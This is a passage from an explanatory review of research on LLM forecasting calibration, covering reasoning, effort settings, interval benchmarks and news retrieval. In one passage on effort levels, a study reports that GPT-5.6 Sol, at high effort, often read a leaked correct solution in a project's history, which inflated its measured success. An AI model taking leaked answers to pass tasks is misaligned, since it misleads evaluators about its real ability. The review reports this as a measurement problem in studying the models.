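A prompt warning the models about overconfidence had almost no effect. Their forecasts were on average 13.7 percentage points away from 50%, slightly further than in the control, and their accuracy did not measurably change.

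In a second study, the researchers combined the more promising prompts, added others from published forecasting systems, and included OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, meaning models trained to think at length before answering. No prompt reliably improved the forecasts. One written by superforecasters, which asks for odds under various conditions, made the Brier score worse by 0.023.

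Prompting a reasoning model to "think step by step" is a weak test of whether reasoning helps, because the model reasons whether or not the prompt asks for it. On question-answering tasks, *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that chain-of-thought prompts improved neither the accuracy nor the calibration of reasoning models over a basic prompt. To measure the effect of reasoning, an experimenter has to prevent the model from reasoning.

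### Emptying the thinking block

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a reasoning model trained for forecasting. The model gives a short answer to each open-ended question and the probability that the answer is correct. One question is where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have his first court hearing, and the correct answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court.

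Normally the model opens a thinking block, fills it with reasoning, closes it and then answers. In the forced-answer version, the researchers started the model's response with a thinking block containing only a blank line, followed by the marker that opens the answer, so the next words the model produced had to be its answer. They ran each version ten times on every question in a main test set of 302 questions and two further sets drawn from Al Jazeera.

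| | Main test set | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Forced answer same as the most common answer with reasoning | 67% | 64% | 56% |

A rank correlation of 0.90 means that the model stated high confidence on nearly the same questions with and without reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues also found no systematic shift in confidence up or down. The correlation alone could not rule one out, because adding ten points to every confidence would leave the ranking unchanged.

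Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the main test set and by less on the other two. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right answer in only 4% of cases, to the same wrong answer in 72%, and presumably to a different wrong answer in the rest. The right answer was usually not among the candidates that the model rated as likely before reasoning, and reasoning seldom added it.

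These results suggest that any effect on calibration is small. If average confidence stays the same and accuracy rises by 1.9 points, an overconfident model becomes 1.9 points less overconfident on average. Confidence could still become better or worse matched to individual questions, but a correlation of 0.90 limits how much the model can have changed which questions it is more or less confident about.

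The researchers also asked which questions benefit from reasoning. With an empty thinking block, they read off the model's probabilities for its eight likeliest answers and measured how widely these were spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 0.69 if two answers share it equally. On the test set it ranged from 0 to 2.1. The researchers then divided the questions into thirds:

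| Spread of the answers before reasoning | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

They conclude that reasoning helps mainly in the middle group. The table supports this only weakly, because the gain in the high group is also four points and each group has only about a hundred questions. The spread can still be used to save money. A simple classifier that used it to decide when the model should answer at once cut generated tokens by 30 to 47%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Stated confidence was a poorer guide, because it reflects how hard a question is more than whether reasoning would change the answer.

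The experiment covers one family of models, which its developer had already trained to forecast. That training may have taught the model to give answers in one step that it previously had to reason out. Most prompts in the main test set also contained news articles, so the model usually had evidence to use even when it was forced to answer without written reasoning. A system that has to work out what to search for could depend on reasoning much more.

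### How an answer can firm up while confidence stays put

Reasoning hardly changed the model's stated confidence, but on 67% of the test questions it concentrated probability on the leading answer. This can happen because the model produces the stated confidence and the answer's probability separately, although both look like a probability of being right.

Before it writes each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. These probabilities show how likely it is to give one answer rather than another. The stated confidence, such as "0.5", is text that the model writes after its answer, and it may not match those probabilities.

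Suppose that, without reasoning, the model has a 50% chance of answering that the hearing will be in Westminster, a 30% chance of answering Belfast and a 20% chance of answering Dublin. It then reasons through the articles and concludes that Westminster is the best guess. After writing this, it has a 95% chance of answering Westminster because it only has to repeat its conclusion, although the hearing is no more likely to be held there. If the model states 50% confidence both with and without reasoning, and such answers are right half the time, its stated confidence is well calibrated in both cases, whereas the 95% would be badly overconfident as a forecast.

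The uncertainty has moved from the answer into the reasoning. Another run might follow a different line of argument and settle on Belfast. Over all the lines of reasoning that the model might write:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

Each of the last factors can be close to 0 or 1 even when the total is 50%. A single run shows only one of these factors, so estimating the total takes several runs.

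Tests on questions about images show the same split. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared vision-language models with and without reasoning. In most settings, reasoning made the word probabilities worse calibrated, and in one case their ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and dataset where the comparison was possible. So whether reasoning harms calibration depends on which measure of confidence researchers use, and they can't apply results for word probabilities to probabilities that the model states.

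Agreement also has a weakness, because it depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Sarfati and colleagues ran a smaller model of the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, with ten runs on each of 296 questions. The share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Accuracy stayed at about 37% until the temperature passed 1.6, when the model began to produce malformed answers.

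Stated confidence stayed at about 50% throughout. The 8B model was therefore overconfident by about 13 points, and remained so even as its runs increasingly contradicted one another. Each run has no access to the others, so it can't lower its confidence in response to their disagreement. However, even before any reasoning, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations could predict fairly well whether its answer would be right.

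### When training removes the advantage

If training can teach a model to give good probabilities at once, reasoning first should matter less after that training. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested this on biological hypotheses, such as whether a given drug raises a given gene's activity in a given cancer cell line. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers already have the result of the experiment that settles each hypothesis.

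The researchers started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that can run with or without thinking. Before training, it did better with thinking. They trained one copy to think first and another to state its probability at once, rewarding both with one minus the squared error (the Brier score). After training, thinking first no longer gave an advantage. The copy that answered at once reached an average reward of 0.830 on the validation questions, and the copy that thought first reached 0.817. These correspond to Brier scores of about 0.170 and 0.183. Both copies were well calibrated on the test questions.

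The comparison has a flaw that favors the immediate answer. The copy that reasoned first trained on half as many attempts per step, and the researchers took its best version from step 2,400, compared with step 4,200 for the other copy. With equal training, it might have caught up. Even so, the result shows that good calibration on this task doesn't require written reasoning. Igoe and colleagues link this result to earlier findings that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

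Training also changed how strongly the model reacted to each new piece of evidence. They measured a reaction as the change in log odds:

w = ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂)) − ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the probability before the new result and p₂ the probability after it. Without thinking, the untrained model changed its probabilities about eight times as much as the outcomes justified, though random variation between its answers exaggerates this figure somewhat. After training, the copy that answered at once changed its probabilities by about the right amount. Thinking kept one small advantage after training, as it still reduced the extra weight the model gave to evidence near the start of the list.

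The task differs from forecasting events in several ways. Exactly half of the hypotheses are true by design, whereas most questions on forecasting platforms resolve no. Two leading models that had no training on the task, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones but scored no better than a constant forecast of 50%, largely because their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, although it is a bias towards no. The evidence also comes as short, structured summaries of measurements, and the forecaster doesn't have to judge whether a source is reliable or how much a political situation might change before the deadline.

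### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

Confidence before reasoning is also hard to compare with confidence after it, because the two may refer to different things. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points this out for tasks where a model has to produce an answer, such as a mathematics problem. Before reasoning, the model has no answer, so its confidence can only be an estimate of how likely it is to solve the problem. Afterwards, its confidence is about whether the particular solution it has produced is right.

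Suppose a model solves a problem in six runs out of ten. Before a run, its confidence should be 60%. Afterwards, it should perhaps be 95% if the solution checks out and 10% if the steps contradict each other. A researcher who scored the estimates from before and after the run as forecasts of the same thing would see confidence become more extreme, and might mistake the effect of new evidence for overconfidence.

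Finlay and colleagues trained models to state both numbers, rewarding the first for matching the share of runs that solved the problem and the second for matching whether the run's own answer was correct. On mathematics problems, their 7B model's second number had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that trained only one number. On question sets unlike its training data, the 7B model's confidence rose after reasoning by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong, so reasoning helped it slightly in judging its own answers.

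They then swapped the two rewards to check whether the pairing mattered. On the mathematics problems, the swap made the 30B model's ECE much worse (0.087 instead of 0.022) but the 7B model's slightly better (0.024 instead of 0.028). On the three unfamiliar question sets, the swap made both models' calibration worse.

The forced-answer experiment avoids this problem because Eternis-Forecaster gave its confidence after its answer in both versions. However, the answers differed between the two versions in about a third of cases.

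The distinction disappears for a yes-or-no event, provided that the model states the probability of the event. If a model gives a 25% chance that OpenAI files its S-1 by the deadline, then changes its estimate to 12% after reasoning, both are forecasts of the same event, and the same outcome settles both.

The distinction matters again if the model has to choose yes or no and then rate its choice. If an event has a true probability of 30%, and a model randomly answers no in 70% of runs and yes in 30%, the chance that its answer will be right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% before it answers. Afterward, that chance is 70% if it answered no and 30% if it answered yes. The probability of the event stays at 30% throughout. A prompt that doesn't specify which of these numbers to report can cause the confusion that probably spoiled GPT-5.2's result on KalshiBench.

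Two well-calibrated sets of probability forecasts for the same events must have the same average. If reasoning changes a model's average forecast, then its forecasts were biased before the reasoning, after it, or both. PaLM 2's forecasts rose on average when it gave a rationale, so at least one of its two sets must have been miscalibrated. Reasoning can also improve forecasts without changing their average, by spreading them out. Forecaster B's recalibrated forecasts of 0.7 and 0.1, for example, beat forecaster A's constant 0.4 with the same average.

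## Longer reasoning in models trained to reason

Most developers of reasoning models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. This setting, called reasoning effort, typically ranges from "none" or "low" to "high" or "max". KalshiBench compared different models, but researchers can also measure the effect of longer reasoning by running the same model at two effort levels.

### What the effort setting changes

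Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight models at several effort levels on mathematics, science and programming tasks. They found that effort works more like a multiplier on computation than a cap on it. On problems that a model solved at every level, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, whereas with a cap the model could have solved the easy ones quickly and stopped.

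When they had tools, the models also spent more steps checking their work at higher effort and searched more often for existing answers. In one set of programming tasks, the project's history accidentally contained the correct solution. GPT-5.6 Sol read that solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and in 75.0% at its "extra high" setting. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

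Leakage could distort forecasting tests in the same way, because a model that searches more at high effort will probably find more pages that reveal the answer.

Developers also use the same level names to mean different things. For example, "high" is the lowest level at which the open model GLM-5.2 reasons at all.

For tasks with checkable answers, Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest reasoning level and raising it only after an answer fails a check. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level. Forecasters can't check a forecast until the outcome is known, so they have to choose the level in advance.

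### Eight pairs of bots

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered eight models twice, once at a standard setting and once with higher reasoning. This is the closest thing to a controlled test on live questions. All the bots used the same prompt, and in general each searched for news, made five forecasts and submitted a combination of them. The higher setting did better in all eight pairs. If effort made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, the chance of this would be 1 in 256 (one-sided p = 0.004).

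These are the average peer scores for three of the pairs, with 95% confidence intervals, in a ranking of Metaculus' own bots:

| Model | Standard | Higher reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 4.56 (1.33 to 7.79) | 11.32 (7.18 to 15.45) | 6.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.20 (2.88 to 9.52) | 8.94 (6.35 to 11.53) | 2.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.47 (3.68 to 9.26) | 8.62 (5.12 to 12.11) | 2.15 |

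The other five models were Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, o4-mini, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

Peer scores are based on the log score, so if all the questions were yes-no, a lead of 6.76 points would mean that the higher setting gave about 7% more probability to what happened, for example 64% instead of 60%. The intervals overlap in every row, but a paired comparison could still show a clear difference.

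Metaculus warns that the eight comparisons are not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions. This matters most if longer reasoning simply lowered every model's probabilities. About two thirds of the tournament's yes-no questions resolved no, so that shift alone could have improved all eight models' scores, and the comparisons would then be closer to one independent result than to eight.

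The peer score measures accuracy as well as calibration, so the eight wins don't show that longer reasoning reduced overconfidence. The bot also combines five forecasts, which moderates extreme ones, so a single run at high effort could be less well calibrated than the bot's final answer.

How much the standard versions reasoned is also unclear. GPT-5.1 does no hidden reasoning by default, according to *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026). If Metaculus kept that default, the standard bot wrote only the short rationale the prompt asks for, while the other version also reasoned at length beforehand. That could explain why GPT-5.1 gained the most.

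### Effort with and without a fixed procedure

In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 Polymarket questions that resolved in May 2026. They used two procedures at each level. In Think&Search, the usual procedure, GPT-5.4 searches the web, weighs what it finds and states a probability. In AuditForecast, their own procedure, GPT-5.4 first calculates a base probability, using a quantitative model if one fits the question. It then lists factors that the base probability leaves out and multiplies the odds by a number for each factor.

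One question was whether Apple's stock would close above $300 on May 19. From the latest price and the stock's usual daily movements, the model calculated a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. It then multiplied the odds by 0.85 for weak index futures, by 0.78 because the stock had repeatedly failed to stay above $300, and by 1.12 for good earnings and a share buyback:

0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229

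Odds of 0.229 correspond to a probability of 0.229 / 1.229, or about 19%. The stock did not close above $300.

Think&Search did much worse at low effort than at the other two levels, while AuditForecast's performance varied less. AuditForecast had a better Brier score than both Think&Search and the market at all three levels. On the full set of 562 Polymarket questions at medium effort, AuditForecast scored 0.123, Think&Search 0.134 and the market 0.149.

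This suggests that reasoning effort matters most when the model has to plan the work itself, and that a fixed procedure can replace some of that effort. But at medium and high effort, Think&Search also ran far more web searches than AuditForecast, so its better scores may come partly from reading more. Ninety questions are too few to detect small differences, and the effort test was scored only with Brier scores, which don't separate out calibration.

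### Intervals for future quantities

Numerical forecasts show calibration more directly, because we can count how many true values fall inside the forecast intervals. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the silver supply deficit would be in 2025. In the test of reasoning effort, the models received some background on each question but could not search.

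| Model | Coverage: low | Medium | High | Interval score: low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% | 7.43 | 6.97 | 7.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 8.35 | 8.12 | 7.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% | 8.62 | – | 8.29 |

All four models were overconfident at every effort level. Opus 4.5 improved clearly with more effort, by about seven percentage points. With around 1,000 questions, each coverage figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller gains for Sonnet and Gemini and GPT-5.1's dip at high effort could be due to chance.

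The interval score penalizes wide intervals as well as misses, and lower is better. For a 90% interval from l to u, it is:

ln(u / l) + 20 × ln(y / u) if the true value y is above the interval

ln(u / l) + 20 × ln(l / y) if y is below the interval

ln(u / l) if y is inside

Suppose a model forecasts that Tesla will deliver between 300,000 and 400,000 cars, and the true number is 440,000. The interval's width adds 0.29 to the penalty and the miss adds 1.91, for a total of 2.20. An interval from 250,000 to 500,000 would have received a penalty of only 0.69.

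Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that extended reasoning made Opus's intervals both better calibrated and sharper, but the scores don't show that the intervals were sharper. The scoring penalizes misses so heavily that Opus could have improved its score just by widening its intervals, which would reduce its overconfidence without any better knowledge of the quantities. Better central estimates would also raise coverage, even with intervals of the same width. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the interval widths at each effort level.

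A small change to the prompt had an effect of similar size. In a separate test with search, Qin and Andriushchenko found that asking for a 90% interval, rather than leaving the confidence level open, raised coverage from 68.2% to 75.3% for GPT-5.4 and from 67.0% to 73.6% for Opus 4.6.

They also found that when models could decide how often to search, coverage was about 86% on questions where the models stopped after one round and 65% where they took five. This drop doesn't show that longer deliberation hurts coverage, because harder questions probably take more rounds. Comparing long and short chains of thought at a single effort setting would have the same problem, since the model also decides which questions get more thought.

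### Estimates of existing statistics

Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort. However, they asked models to estimate population statistics that researchers can already calculate from existing data, not to forecast. One example was the percentage of Americans in 2017–2018 who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. The 400 questions covered health, personality traits and the labor market, and the models had to give a 95% interval with each estimate.

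The intervals contained between 9% and 44% of the true values, depending on the model and effort level. With the reasoning models pooled, coverage did not differ significantly between effort levels (p = 0.25). The intervals became wider relative to the estimates at higher effort, but they were still far too narrow.

Pooling hides some differences, because the models did not answer the same questions at every effort level. DeepSeek-Reasoner gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions at low effort, where it had 2,000 tokens and often used them all before answering. At high effort it answered every question, and its median error rose from 5.9% to 24.2%, most likely because the few questions it answered at low effort were easy.

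The comparison is cleaner for Claude Opus 4.5, which left fewer than 2% of questions unanswered at every effort level. Its median error was 23.6% at low effort and 22.9% at both medium and high, so more reasoning barely helped. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 39.0% at medium and 37.3% at high.

The wording of the questions may partly explain the very low coverage. At least some of them asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in a survey report normally describes sampling error. If 40% of 1,000 respondents say yes, that interval runs from about 37% to 43%. A model that has never seen the survey should give a much wider range to reflect its own uncertainty. If the models gave the kind of interval a survey report would print, the low coverage is weaker evidence that they were overconfident.

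### Small models and trick questions

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that longer reasoning can make a model overconfident. On their account, the model settles on an answer in its first few words, and what it writes afterwards tends to support it. The model's confidence rises because the argument looks increasingly consistent, but the chance that the answer is right does not change.

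They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without an effort setting, using 47 questions that invite a plausible mistake. In one of them, a frog climbs three meters up a ten-meter wall each day and slides back two each night. The tempting answer is that it takes ten days to reach the top, but it takes eight, because on the eighth day the frog gets there before it can slide back. The prompt told the model how much to reason:

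| Instruction | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 46.1% | 49.3 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Reason for two or three sentences | 73.2% | 24.9 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Work step by step | 65.3% | 33.6 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 73.9% | 24.5 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The average confidence here is the sum of the two columns before it. Hiremath and Hiremath base their main claim on the ECE, which is worst after brief reasoning. But these ECE values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns. Overconfidence in one group of answers can offset underconfidence in another in the difference between average confidence and accuracy, but not in the ECE, so the ECE can't be smaller than that difference. The ECE reported for direct answers is 0.044, but it would have to be at least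 0.493.

The other columns show the opposite. Every kind of reasoning left the model less overconfident than answering directly, since accuracy rose by 19 to 28 points while confidence rose by only about three because it was already close to 100%. The change from brief to step-by-step reasoning fits the theory better, since accuracy fell and confidence rose slightly. But that could easily be noise, because there were 47 questions and only 42% of attempts overall produced usable responses.

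Other evidence is mixed. Hobor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident about climate questions. But *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that GPT-5's stated confidence was better calibrated with about 1,000 reasoning tokens per question than with none.

### Explosive growth

A result about more capable models could be read as evidence that more reasoning is harmful too. The result comes partly from *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), whose benchmark is based on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts its state at later turns, up to turn 270. The researchers then let the game continue, so the questions resolve immediately and the answers can't be in any training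 data.

For quantities such as a civilization's treasury, the model gives five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th. The researchers score them with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be at most z, and y is the true value, then:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

The term 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is a Brier score added up over every possible threshold, and lower is better. Unlike the Brier score, it has no upper limit. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of 300 measles cases and a 10% chance of 10,000, and 300 occur. Its CRPS is 0.01 × 9,700 = 97. If it had put the 10% on a million cases, its CRPS would be about 10,000. Its Brier score on whether there will be more than 1,000 cases would be 0.01 with either forecast.

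Merrill and colleagues compared 28 models' scores with their general capability, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. More capable models had better CRPS values at the shortest horizon (a rank correlation of 0.67) and worse ones at the longest (−0.42), although they did better on yes-no questions about the game. Simulated epidemics and American measles data from 1928 to 1962 showed the same reversal. More capable models did better in a simulation where growth was linear before a crash.

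Merrill and colleagues' explanation is that capable models recognize exponential growth and extrapolate it further. The 90th percentile of these models' forecasts rises with the trend while the 10th stays low. When the growth stops, the 90th percentile is far above the outcome.

Higher percentiles were sometimes better calibrated. At the longest game horizon, on quantities that often decline, the models' 90th percentiles were too low overall, and only 61% of outcomes fell below them when 90% should have. The share was closer to 90% for more capable models. These models were therefore better calibrated at that percentile, but their CRPS values were worse because CRPS depends on how far a forecast overshoots. The models also underestimated collapses. For treasuries at the two longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile.

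These results don't show that more effort does harm, because more capable models also differ from weaker ones in size and training. Merrill and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning in a small additional test, turning on extended thinking for three models on 300 measles series. On 16-week forecasts, the CRPS rose by 3.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and fell by 5.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.4 for GPT-5.1, changes of at most a few percent. At 8 and 12 weeks, thinking helped GPT-5.1 more, lowering its CRPS by about 44.

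Reasoning can fail to improve a forecast even when it includes the right scenario. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, then continued "But following the trend..." and gave medians about seven million times too high. Its forecasts gave almost no weight to the reform.

### What could explain the differences

The studies start from different levels of effort, and the first stretch of reasoning may bring most of the benefit. GPT-5.1 gained more than the other two models in the Metaculus table but almost nothing in QuantSightBench, where the lowest setting already included some reasoning. Think&Search did badly only at low effort, and GPT-5.2's estimates of population statistics improved up to medium effort and then leveled off. In the forced-answer experiment, however, removing all written reasoning barely changed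 Eternis-Forecaster's confidence, though that model had already been trained to forecast.

Reasoning also can't supply missing facts. Opus 4.5 took both numerical tests at the same three effort levels. Its coverage rose with effort on future quantities, where it could work towards an estimate from background information, but its error hardly changed on population statistics, where it mostly had to remember or guess a number. If it doesn't know a smoking rate, more thought might at best lead it to widen its interval.

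Model size may matter for the trick questions. When answering directly, Llama 3.3 70B was overconfident by 15.5 points, compared with 49.3 for the 8B model, but Hiremath and Hiremath did not test the larger model with reasoning. Among the leading models, size or skill does not reliably predict which ones benefit. GPT-5.1 had the best coverage and did not gain from more reasoning effort, while Gemini 3 Pro had the worst and gained only two points.

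The effect of longer reasoning on calibration also depends on the type of answer. A model can correct an overconfident yes-no forecast by moving one number towards 50%, but for an interval it has to judge how far off its estimate could be in each direction. If longer reasoning improves the estimate and the model narrows the interval to match, coverage stays the same even though the forecast is more useful. Qin and Andriushchenko suspect this happened with GPT-5.1, although its interval score was no better at high effort than at low.

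Trick questions and forecasts also call for different levels of confidence. Someone who has worked through the frog problem correctly should be almost certain of the answer, but no amount of thought in January should make anyone certain that a company will file for a stock market listing by March. A model that learned to reason mainly on problems with definite answers might carry that certainty over to forecasts, though none of these experiments tests this.

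Metaculus could check calibration directly with the forecasts it already has. Each of the 16 bots in its eight pairs faced roughly 170 yes-no questions, so few that even a perfectly calibrated bot would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.08. A single pair would therefore reveal only a large difference in calibration. Comparing average forecasts with the share of events that happened would at least show whether higher effort had shifted all eight models' forecasts towards no.

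## Searching for and reading evidence

Reasoning can't supply facts that a model lacks, but retrieval can. It also gives the model new material to misread.

### From question to summary

Many later systems follow the pattern that Halawi and colleagues used in 2024. A model writes search queries, some addressing the question directly and others based on sub-questions. For example, a question about an election leads to searches on campaign finances and the economy as well as the polls. News services return articles from before the forecast date. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from its title and first 250 words, and the system drops articles with low ratings and summarizes the rest. The forecasting model reads the 15 most relevant summaries.

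Evidence can get lost at any of these steps. The filter may drop an article whose key fact is in the tenth paragraph, and a summary may turn "is considering" into "plans".

Most of the system's improvement came from the news, which lowered its Brier score from 0.206 to 0.186. Fine-tuning then lowered it by another 0.007.

Halawi and colleagues also found that the system did better on questions with more articles, but those questions may be easier. Limiting the test set to questions with at least five relevant articles improved the system's score from 0.179 to 0.175, but it improved the human crowd's score more, from 0.149 to 0.142. The system also gained less than the crowd as questions neared resolution. The researchers suspect that it kept hedging even when the news was decisive, which fits its underconfidence.

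### What new evidence should do to a forecast

Suppose a model gives OpenAI's S-1 filing a 10% chance and is about to search the news. There is a one in four chance that it finds reports of talks with banks, which would justify a forecast of 25%. Otherwise it finds nothing, which would justify 5%. The average of the two is still 10%:

0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%

Searching, like reasoning, can change a single forecast a lot, but the average of well-calibrated forecasts should be the same before and after the search.

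With p as the forecast before the search and q as the forecast after it, the expected Brier score changes from p(1 − p) to:

p(1 − p) − variance of q

In the example it falls from 0.090 to 0.0825. Evidence is therefore more useful the further it moves well-calibrated forecasts apart. Thinking more about the same documents can also improve a forecast, but only if the model had not already made full use of them.

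The example also shows how a model's forecasts can come to lean towards yes. If a model raises its forecast from 10% to 25% when it finds reports of talks, but leaves it at 10% when it finds nothing, its forecasts will average almost 14%. The average is too high because finding no reports is also evidence, and should have lowered the forecast.

### More news, higher forecasts

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, measured such a lean in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B. The models forecast 500 ForecastBench questions, only 15% of which resolved yes, both with and without articles from a fixed archive of 17.4 million. The steps were much the same as those in Halawi and colleagues' system.

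Lu and Zhang measured discrimination using the AUC, or area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. A score of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect. Adding the same amount to every forecast leaves the AUC unchanged.

| Forecaster | AUC | ECE | Average forecast | Average forecast minus share of yes | Brier score |
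|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 0.707 | 0.183 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.159 |
| Qwen, news | 0.722 | 0.343 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.250 |
| Qwen, news, "calibrated" version | 0.744 | 0.242 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.184 |
| Hermes, no news | 0.719 | 0.270 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.192 |
| Hermes, news | 0.750 | 0.325 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.226 |

News slightly improved both models' discrimination and clearly worsened their calibration. The gain in Qwen's AUC is weak evidence by itself, because only about 75 of the events happened and each AUC has a standard error of about 0.035. Qwen's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%, which is too large a change to be chance.

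In all five rows of the table, ECE is almost identical to the difference between the average forecast and the share of questions that resolved yes. The two can be equal only if the forecasts in every group err in the same direction, so these models' forecasts were too high in nearly every group.

Subtracting that difference from every forecast would lower the Brier score by the square of the difference. Qwen would then score about 0.13 and Hermes about 0.12, with or without news. Always forecasting 15% scores 0.127. The difference therefore explains nearly all the harm from the news, but the news would not help much even if the difference were removed.

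Forecasts also rose with the number of documents, from an average of 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Part of this rise could be justified, since an event that is about to happen may attract more coverage. But the overall averages compare forecasts on the same 500 questions, and the rise in those averages moved the forecasts further from the outcomes. One likely reason is that newspapers write about things that might happen and seldom report that nothing has happened. A relevance filter then favors the articles that discuss the event.

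The "calibrated" version of Qwen had a prompt that stressed base rates and told it to discount speculative coverage. Its lean was smaller, but it also read at most five documents instead of ten and had a stricter relevance filter, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of reading less.

### Counting the same news twice

Several articles often repeat one announcement. Suppose a report doubles the odds of the S-1 filing. That justifies raising a forecast from 10% to 18%. If five newspapers carry the report and the model treats them as independent, it doubles the odds five times and raises the forecast to 78%.

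The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a formula that can correct for this. After each search, a model rates from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen (r₁) and if it were not (r₀). The program then updates the odds:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + α × ln((r₁ + 0.5) / (r₀ + 0.5))

With α = 1, every search counts in full, but the best values were between 0 and 0.35. At 0.35, the five newspaper reports would raise the forecast from 10% to only 27%. When the model rated the raw search results without seeing earlier evidence, the best α was 0.05, which means forecasts were best when those results barely counted. Overlapping documents are one reason a low α works best, but unreliable ratings would have the same effect.

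Murphy compared the formula with letting the model revise its own probability after each search. Both methods used the same evidence on 80 questions with 154 outcomes. The starting forecast was the market price, or 50% if there was no market price.

| Forecast | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| After search, best version of the formula | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| After search, model's own revisions | 0.088 | 0.083 |

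The model's own revisions did better, even though Murphy had chosen α to suit these questions. Search improved accuracy considerably, without any sign of the damage that Lu and Zhang found. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.08 on 154 outcomes, so the final ECE of 0.083 could be entirely noise. The fall from 0.117 is also too small to prove that search improved calibration. Murphy tested much stronger models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may explain why those models did not share the small models' lean, though the questions and search tools also differed.

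### Three ways to misread the news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked at cases where news turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They gave four models 150 questions from the first half of 2025, once without news and once with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. They describe three kinds of error.

Models sometimes gave too much weight to the latest headlines. One question asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, a model put the probability at 34% and answered no. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and setting records, it raised the probability to 54% and answered yes. The correct answer was no. Karkar and Chopra call this an overconfident bet, but 54% is close to even odds, and a single outcome can't show that it was too high.

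Rumors caused a larger change on the question of whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, the model gave this a 15% probability, citing precedent and the difficulty of changing policy. After reading headlines that such a rise was "likely", it gave a probability of 65%. No such tariff took effect by the deadline.

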